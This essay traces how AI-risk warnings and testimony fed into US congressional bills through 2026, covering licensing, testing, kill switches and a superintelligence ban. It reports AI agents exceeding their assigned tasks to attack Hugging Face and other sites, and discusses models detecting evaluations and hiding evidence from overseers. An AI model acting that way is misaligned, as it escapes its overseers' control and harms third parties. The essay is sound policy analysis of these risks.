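The mood in Congress changed quickly after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had worked there for only four months and gave up his shares when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

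Coxon's main claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, and some of them confirmed it, so it did not depend on how many of the company's secrets he could learn in four months. However, one committee's senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon's warning was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a proposed select committee on AI, partly because its members could study the subject for everyone else.

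Hawley responded by investigating OpenAI. In a letter to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face, he pointed out that more AI experts were warning of existential risks and mentioned three Anthropic researchers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In July 2023, his first questions had been about Google's stake in Anthropic. The researchers' warnings or the attack may have changed his priorities, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

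On 16 September, Hinton and Tegmark briefed senators privately at Sanders's invitation, together with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack. Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the danger more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Marcus had asked senators for much the same thing in May 2023.

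A week later Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, held an online session on a possible US–China agreement to slow AI development and reduce the risk of losing control. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Latest News* called it a hearing, but the committee's own list, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Hearings*, does not include it. It was therefore apparently a "shadow hearing", which minority members organise without the chair and which cannot compel anyone to testify.

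Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, told a House panel about simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents turned into crises, and argued that good governance does not slow innovation (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). Simulations can show how a crisis might unfold, but they are poor evidence of how often one would happen, because the designers choose the starting conditions.

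Khanna then wrote to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. He asked whether they planned to build self-improving AI, how they would shut it down, and whether they would accept independent inspections. They had ignored his earlier request to join American companies in slowing down, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He also asked the Director of National Intelligence to assess whether the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system.

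Kokotajlo testified on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chaired. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts the development of AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also testified.

### Who spoke where

The table lists sessions at which loss of control came up. Congress held many other AI hearings in these years on subjects such as jobs and copyright.

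| Date | Session | University speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, hearing | Toner (Georgetown), Harris (Berkeley) | Saunders, Mitchell |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee, hearing | None among the main witnesses | Clark, Beall |
| 16 April 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee, roundtable | Overton (George Washington) | Atkinson, Beall |
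| End of April 2026 | Sanders, public discussion | Tegmark (MIT), Krueger (Montréal), Xue (Tsinghua) | Zeng |
| 16 September 2026 | Sanders, private briefing | Hinton (Toronto, emeritus), Tegmark (MIT) | Cotra |
| 23 September 2026 | House China committee Democrats, shadow hearing | None named in news reports | Vogel |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate disaster management subcommittee, hearing | Ohm (Georgetown) | Kokotajlo |
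| Early December 2026 | House China committee Democrats, shadow hearing | None | Bourgon, Chang, Egan |

In 2026 the university computer scientists and physicists on this list spoke only at Sanders's events. This may have more to do with who controlled Congress than with the scientists. Republicans chaired the committees, so Sanders and Khanna could not call formal hearings themselves. The university speakers at the Oversight roundtable and Hawley's hearing were law professors, which fits Hawley's long interest in letting people sue AI companies.

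The witnesses at the December session came from research and policy groups: Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress, according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. Bourgon had also been a guest at one of Schumer's forums in 2023. Khanna called for worldwide pauses on AGI and self-improving AI, compulsory kill switches and audits, and a way to verify that China was complying.

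On 5 October 2026 Kokotajlo, Coxon and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified to the New York City Council. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified, under oath, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). This made the session more useful in one way than those in Washington, because council members could put the critics' claims directly to the companies.

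### AI that does AI research

The biggest change since July 2023 is in how the witnesses expect people to lose control. Bengio started with an already superhuman system and asked whether anyone could stop it. In his spoken statement, Kokotajlo (2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) instead described how companies might build such a system without keeping track of what they were doing.

He said AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now trying to automate the rest of their research. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he expected companies with automated research to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger. People would then be like a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AIs. They would depend on explanations written by AI to understand its work, even as that work got faster. He quoted Dan Selsam, an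 OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more.

This is easier to test than Bengio's argument, because researchers can measure how much work AI does and how carefully people check it. But most of the evidence comes from the companies. Code is also only part of research, so people could still decide which experiments to run even if AI wrote all the code.

It is also unclear how much faster automated research would be. If half the time in a project is spent waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. Kokotajlo's fear of runaway speed is more convincing if AI can also find ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

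### A real incident, and the problem of noticing the next one

In 2023 Bengio had to rely largely on a thought experiment about a superhuman AI with a bank account. Russell cited Sydney's love letters and the flawed Go programs. Kokotajlo could cite the attack on Hugging Face. He said the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks and did it anyway. They had apparently received some training to behave well and scored reasonably on tests of their behaviour.

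Two steps in the professors' argument were that AI agents may do things nobody asked for and that their developer may not notice. The attack is much better evidence for both than anything the professors had. Stan reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found them passing messages on at least ten other sites. None of this shows that the agents wanted to survive or take power, or that a more capable group of agents could have resisted OpenAI's efforts to contain it.

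Outsiders also know less about these incidents than they need to. Kokotajlo said that several groups of agents went rogue and that at least one seriously compromised OpenAI's systems. METR investigated only one incident, and OpenAI gave it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why such behaviour will become harder to detect. AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Researchers can learn less than before from a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. And AI is getting so good at hacking that it might be able to hide the evidence of what it has done.

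Published evidence already supported his first reason. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous goals, and that a safe model passes a test of its behaviour 99 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 11 per cent. If the dangerous model recognises the test and passes 98 per cent of the time, the chance stays just below 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's claim that such tests will soon provide "almost no evidence" about new situations would be right in the second case. Nobody has shown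 that current models are that good at hiding dangerous goals, and inspectors could still learn something from incidents after release.

### Asking companies to spend less computing power on research

Kokotajlo asked Congress for far more transparency about AI companies, which Marcus and the July 2023 witnesses had also wanted in various forms. He also made a newer request, to reduce the share of computing power that the companies use for AI research and development. Recent estimates put this share at about half for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he suggested cutting it to perhaps 10 per cent. The rest could go to customers and safety research.

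The cut would leave AI research with a fifth of its former computing power, but the effect would shrink as the companies bought more chips. If their total computing power doubled every year, the amount used for research would return to its old level after about two years and four months. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit that amount rather than research's share of the total. It would also have to define research carefully, since a company could learn from experiments labelled as customer service or safety work.

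He judged success by whether progress towards automated research slowed at the two companies. This is a better test than executives' promises. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said they agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but in his view they had not yet meaningfully done so. Outsiders could apply his test only if the companies published the relevant measurements, so his second request depends on the first.

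Khanna, like Bengio in 2023, wanted an agreement with China, partly because a limit on two American companies would not slow their rivals.

### How long does Congress have?

Hinton reportedly gave lawmakers about a year to act. The Senate published no transcript of its September briefing, so it is unclear what he expected to happen if they took longer. The figure is best understood as his expert judgement. In May 2023 he had predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, but said he was not very confident.

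Other forecasts give more time, though they are about different events. Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Khanna told the December session that AGI might be a reality by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of researchers, asked 2,778 of them when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. But the survey took place in autumn 2023, and a similar one a year earlier had put the 50 per cent date at 2060, so researchers were already revising their estimates quickly.

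Hinton's deadline may not conflict with Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo testified 27 months before the end of 2028. If Congress needed 15 months to pass a law and make companies comply, it would have to start within a year of his testimony to have the rules in place by then. Under the survey's forecast, Congress could wait much longer, although that forecast also included a one-in-ten chance that the machines would arrive by 2027.

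## Licensing, safety testing and development limits: from testimony to bills

Marcus, Bengio and Russell all asked senators in 2023 for outside checks on AI before release, and several later bills include such checks. Many other people were making the same requests, so the professors' testimony may not have influenced the bills.

### How to trace a witness's influence

The best evidence that testimony influenced a bill is a sponsor naming the witness or the hearing as the source of an idea. A bill that repeats an unusual idea or phrase from the testimony is weaker evidence. A bill that merely follows a hearing on the same subject is very little evidence of influence.

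An unusual idea in a bill is stronger evidence of a witness's influence than a popular one. In an invented example, 80 per cent of senators whom a witness had persuaded would put licensing in an AI bill, and so would 40 per cent of other senators, because the idea was popular. Finding licensing in a bill would then only double the odds that the witness had influenced it. If the bill contained a rare rule that 20 per cent of the persuaded senators would include but only 1 per cent of the others, the odds would rise twentyfold.

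An idea that a sponsor proposed before a hearing can't have come from that hearing. If a sponsor quotes a scientist's interview or open letter, the scientist may have influenced the bill, but the quotation isn't evidence that the testimony did.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, six weeks after Bengio and Russell testified. CSET, Murdick's research centre at Georgetown, listed the framework's five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

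The senators proposed requiring companies to get a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations such as face recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* reports that an oversight body could audit companies and that people could sue over privacy violations and other harms. The senators also wanted to limit exports of AI technology to adversaries, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

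All five parts had come up before the witnesses spoke on 25 July, so the ideas can't have come from that afternoon's spoken testimony. In his opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal listed licences for high-risk AI development, testing by third parties or a new government body, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, transparency, and access to data for researchers. Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. The two men had introduced their bill on lawsuits and Section 230 in June.

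Earlier testimony may still have mattered. Blumenthal had read Bengio's and Russell's written statements, and he said his list built on the previous hearing, held in May with Marcus, Altman and Montgomery. But he didn't say which of them had persuaded him, and Altman had asked for licences more directly than Marcus, who wanted a safety review. CSET saw a different precedent in its own director's House testimony that June, which had raised the possibility of an agency to license AI software.

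In May, Hawley doubted that an agency would work and preferred lawsuits, but by September he supported both. The witnesses may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted Blumenthal's oversight body in exchange for Blumenthal's support for lawsuits.

Blumenthal's July statement did include one idea that looks like Bengio's, that the new agency should invest in countermeasures against out-of-control AI. Bengio had proposed this in writing. However, none of the framework's five headings was about research. The framework's phrase "safety brakes" had appeared in a Microsoft policy paper in May 2023, although the senators used it partly to mean notice and human review of decisions about people.

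Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley did not introduce a bill on testing advanced AI until two years after the framework.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

That bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, reached the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that refused could not release the system, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

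The department's testers would run classified evaluations and try to get round each model's safeguards as skilled criminals might. Testing would be compulsory, but this is not licensing, because a developer could release a model even after an alarming report. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and Congress would decide whether to adopt it. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

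The restriction on release would also do little about what happens inside a company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, including any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when the limit is 500. The department is supposed to estimate how likely such incidents are, but its estimates would mean little unless testers also graded how serious each incident was.

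The bill names no academic, but it covers several dangers that Bengio and Russell described to the same two senators, including AI that copies itself or resists being switched off. Its most distinctive wording, the definition based on 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", repeats a phrase from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Bengio had suggested using computing power to decide which models to register, as had many others.

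The bill went to the Commerce Committee, while the professors had testified to a Judiciary subcommittee. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, which recorded no action after the referral. That member was Marsha Blackburn, who joined in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. A draft AI bill from her office contains an evaluation programme with the same name. She had heard Russell say in 2023 that the industry could not regulate itself, but neither bill shows that his answer persuaded her.

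In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in their letter the senators cited recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" and said that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the midterm elections.

### Testing and shutdown bills in 2026

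Other lawmakers proposed their own testing requirements that summer. In June, Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

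The two then split the draft so that each committee could deal with its own subject. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would set each company's duties according to what its systems can do, and independent organisations would check compliance. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Outside audits are close to what Bengio requested, but the link to him is weak because Obernolte has a degree in AI and another House member told Saxena that large developers already supported third-party auditing.

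In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July to create a framework for testing advanced models before release, along with voluntary incident reports. He later introduced another bill on AI risk management with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to what Russell proposed, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more likely cause than his 2023 testimony. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, and it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was responsible for the attack, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Russell had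 asked the Senate for a kill switch in July 2023 and for one that a regulator could operate that December. But the term is common, and California's legislature had passed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

### Sanders's bills to stop construction and ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders names scientists much more often than the other sponsors. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. Its findings quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and a call by Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence. His office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center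 Moratorium Act*, also mentions Russell.

None of this comes from testimony. Sanders was quoting public statements, and the press release named Bengio and Russell because they had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Business leaders are also much more prominent than scientists in the findings. Hinton is the only academic among the ten people whose warnings are listed, and the others include Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the head of Ford.

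Sanders and Greg Casar announced their more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Hinton and Tegmark's private Senate briefing took place between those dates, so it can't have prompted the bill. But Tegmark had appeared at Sanders's public discussion in April and could have influenced him then.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to release advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A board of AI experts would advise the department. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which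 MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence, and its sponsors have given two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily do so after modification. Some models already on sale might meet that test. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower, requiring the AI to exceed human performance across most domains. Developers would need to know which definition applied because they could face 20 years in prison.

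Sanders and Casar seem to have drawn their wording more from another bill than from any professor. Part of the summary's definition closely follows Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which also covers AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" certain abilities. But that bill requires three abilities together: working alone for long periods, matching people at most tasks, and potentially changing itself in ways that escape human control. Sanders and Casar dropped two of the three.

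They also went further than the scientists Sanders quotes. Bengio and Hinton called for a prohibition that could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas a permanent ban would stay in force even if researchers solved the problem, unless Congress repealed it.

When Sanders introduced the bill, he said "Scientists have been clear" about the threat, but the press release does not name any. The supporters the Los Angeles Times quoted worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which fits a wider shift in who is giving the warnings, from professors to industry insiders.

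### Sanders's speech of 2 December 2026

Sanders cited scientists again when he called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. He said he was not an expert but listened to experts, according to the Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He repeated Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent estimate and Hinton's remark that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He also quoted Bengio as saying that "We're playing with fire" and that nobody yet knew how to make sure machines wouldn't turn against people. Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

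The speech is good evidence that the two scientists influenced how Sanders argues for his bill, but weaker evidence of what scientists in general believe, because he chose people who were already alarmed. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he also claimed that most scientists think AI could become smarter than people in the very near future. The 2023 survey of AI researchers does not support this, since it put the chance at 50 per cent by 2047. Opinion may have moved since then, but Sanders would need a newer survey to show it.

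Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could veto the bill.

### Where the three professors' requests ended up

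The table compares the main requests with the closest later proposals. None of the pending bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Closest proposal | Link to the testimony | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Bengio, Russell | 2023 framework | Weak: Altman had asked for them, and Blumenthal had already listed them | Never enacted |
| Outside testing before release | Marcus, Bengio, Russell | 2023 framework; AI Risk Evaluation Act; FRONTIER Act | Moderate for the framework, since Blumenthal credited the May hearing; weak for the bills | Both bills introduced |
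| A new agency | Marcus, Bengio, Russell | 2023 framework; Sanders-Casar bill | Moderate for the framework; weak for the bill | Bill introduced |
| Access for researchers | Marcus | 2023 framework | Moderate: Blumenthal credited the May hearing | Never enacted |
| Limits on fake political content | Bengio, Russell | Klobuchar's election bill | Weak: she had raised the danger before they spoke | Lapsed in January 2025 |
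| No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Russell | Bill by Lieu and Senator Edward Markey | None: the bill came first | Partly reflected in a 2024 defence law |
| A kill switch | Russell | AI Kill Switch Act | Weak: the sponsors were responding to an attack | Introduced |
| Recall of unsafe systems | Marcus, Russell | Removal of dangerous abilities in the Sanders-Casar bill | Weak: the methods differ | Introduced |
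| A ban on powerful systems not shown to be safe | Bengio | Sanders-Casar bill | Weak: Sanders quotes Bengio's public statements | Introduced |

In December 2024 Congress passed a defence law that made human control over nuclear launches US policy. The law is in line with Russell's rule on nuclear weapons, but his testimony did not start the legislative effort. Markey and Lieu had introduced their bill on the subject in April 2023, three months before he testified.

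### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Critics of licensing share Marcus's worry that costly rules would favour the biggest companies. A $5 million review, for example, is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that licensing could make AI less safe. If it left only a few companies, a flaw in one model could affect many products. Mądry had warned the House about the same danger. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licences would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper.

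Altman's answer, to license only the most capable models, is convincing for advanced AI, because a developer that can afford $100 million of computing power can probably afford a safety review. It is less convincing for the high-risk uses that also required licences under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. A small company can make face-recognition software but might struggle to pay for the same review as Microsoft. Congress could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or have government scientists test the systems for free, as in the AI Risk Evaluation Act. But that bill provides no new money, so the Department of Energy might not have enough testers.

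Executives' support for regulation does not settle whether it is justified. Two days before Sanders's speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level of capability. They wanted shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). This is a sound argument for binding rules, but a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs could make the same argument. Trump has made nearly the opposite objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

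Whether licensing keeps out newcomers depends partly on who makes the decisions. In July 2026 the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises stockbrokers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Lau and colleagues. Such a body could hire specialists quickly, but the companies it supervised might heavily influence it. A newcomer would be harder to keep out if a government regulator made the decisions under strict conflict-of-interest rules, published its reasons and had a deadline for each application.

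A pause can also protect market leaders. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies with advanced models might be able to keep selling them while newcomers had to stop developing theirs. The sponsors could reduce this advantage by setting a deadline for the new department to start reviewing applications.

### Where to set the threshold

A licensing law also needs a way to decide which models it covers. Computing power is a popular measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the right threshold is hard to choose. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, the senators' example in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, only a fifth of the threshold the same senators chose in 2025.

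Newer designs make the problem worse. Researchers often estimate training calculations as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of training tokens. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion adjustable values for each token. If Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an invented figure, the total would be 6 × 55 billion × 40 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵. That would be about an eighth of the threshold, so Amazon could release one of the largest open models without any federal testing.

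Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, made a more general objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep improving, and a model can give better answers if it spends more time on a problem after training. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. It will also gradually apply to smaller companies as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $25 million after five years.

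In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed using computing power only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look. Regulators would then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. They could set the threshold fairly low, since a harmless model above it would need only a short test. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models, but some small ones would still fall below it. The proposal also depends on tests good enough to tell which models are dangerous, and Amodei had warned senators in 2023 that such tests did not yet exist.

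Congress would also have to decide who can change the threshold. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That would stop the department from extending its own powers but could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

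## Research funding, labelling and child safety: from testimony to law or deadlock

University researchers also asked Congress for measures that would cost AI companies less than licensing or lawsuits, such as public money for computing and testing, access to social media data, and labels on AI-made content. Meanwhile, lawmakers worked on proposals about fake intimate images and children's use of chatbots, where parents and victims had more influence than professors. Most of these proposals got further than the licensing bills.

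### Public computers for researchers

Few universities can afford the computing power that large AI models need. In 2020 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University proposed a national computing cloud for researchers. Congress created a task force to study the idea, and Li joined it. In January 2023 the task force recommended a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Based on a figure Russell gave that July, investors were putting about as much into AGI start-ups every day or two as the resource would cost in a year.

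The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2023, the month Amodei asked the Senate to fund the resource. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended, so Obernolte had to reintroduce it.

Researchers got part of what they wanted without the bill. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation started a pilot that relied partly on computing time donated by companies. A pilot is easier to cancel than a programme set up by law, and researchers who depend on donated computing may hesitate to criticise the donors. Academics clearly influenced this policy, but mostly through the task force and years of lobbying rather than through hearings. Universities also had an obvious interest in it. The 2024 House task force also recommended supporting basic AI research at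 American universities, which the Computing Research Association singled out as important to its members.

### Money for testing AI

Murdick asked the House for common testing standards, and Amodei and Ng wanted more money for NIST, the federal standards agency. In 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the new AI Safety Institute. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act that year, which would have given the institute a basis in law, but the bill lapsed.

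The institute therefore depended on the executive branch's goodwill. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published a year later would have written the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the 2024 amount, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year.

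The Senate AI Working Group's 2024 *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* had the same limitation. The group, which had organised the closed forums, could only encourage the committee that controls spending to look for ways to fund AI research.

### Access to social media data

In July 2023, Klobuchar questioned Russell about researchers' access to data while promoting the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under the bill, researchers would apply to the National Science Foundation, and large social media platforms would have to supply data for approved projects. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, an OECD official had told Russell that he was about the tenth person to complain that a platform had backed out of a data-sharing agreement. Russell thought people in a democracy had a right to know whether an algorithm was subverting it.

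Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, helped shape this bill, but Russell did not. Persily published a draft of a similar law in October 2021, two months before senators introduced the bill's first version. The 2023 bill had supporters in both parties, including the Republicans Bill Cassidy and John Cornyn, but it lapsed in January 2025 without a committee vote.

Sharing data would cost a large platform little compared with its revenue, but a company may resist it as strongly as an expensive rule because researchers might find something that leads to lawsuits or new regulation. The bill covered social media platforms rather than AI developers, so it would have done little for Marcus, who wanted to know what was in GPT-4's training data.

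### Labels on AI-made content

At the same hearing, Amodei distinguished watermarks, which only software can detect, from labels that people can see. He thought companies could do more about watermarks and Congress more about labels.

Russell defended labels by comparing them to credit card rules. Lenders used to hide their terms in 14 pages of tiny print, he said, until Congress made them display the interest rate and main fees prominently. Klobuchar replied that a credit card offer was hardly comparable to a fake report of a nuclear explosion. Her objection is reasonable, because a lender has to identify itself to collect its money, while someone spreading a hoax can stay anonymous and leave off the label. Bengio similarly warned that not everyone would obey a labelling law.

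Russell also complained that dozens of coalitions were each writing their own labelling standards, and wanted governments to bring them together. Bengio noted that many countries ban political advertising for a period before an election. The First Amendment would probably rule out such a ban in the United States.

In March 2024, Klobuchar and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would have required a notice on political advertisements made with AI. The Senate Rules Committee approved it that May. Klobuchar then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but a Republican senator objected and the bill lapsed. Russell and Bengio probably didn't give her the idea, since she told them in July 2023 that she was already working on a bill to label election material.

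### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim asks. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2.

The bill's supporters mostly credited victims. The best known was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. Cruz often told her story, and the president's wife, Melania Trump, campaigned for the bill.

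Academic testimony about AI risk seems to have played no direct part, but legal scholars had already helped make the case for the law. Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron, both law professors, had argued since 2014 that publishing intimate images without consent should be a crime. Franks also led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that helped lawmakers draft such laws. The group supported the new criminal offence, but Congress passed the removal rule despite the group's warning that people could abuse it by making false complaints about lawful images.

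### Chatbots and children

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering anyone under 18 "AI companions", meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages and could face criminal penalties if their chatbots drew children into sexual conversations or encouraged them to harm themselves.

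The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the age checks would apply only to AI companions, not every chatbot. Senators also removed a reminder every 30 minutes that the user was talking to a machine, but kept one at the start of each conversation. They raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes the broader version, which would require every chatbot user to have an account and a verified age.

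Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* attributed the unanimous vote to parents' accounts of what chatbots had done to their children. Psychologists had some influence too. Mitch Prinstein, a professor who was also a senior official of the American Psychological Association, testified alongside parents in September 2025. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* reported that the office of Blake Moore, who sponsored the House version, cited the association's finding that young people are less likely than adults to check what a chatbot tells them.

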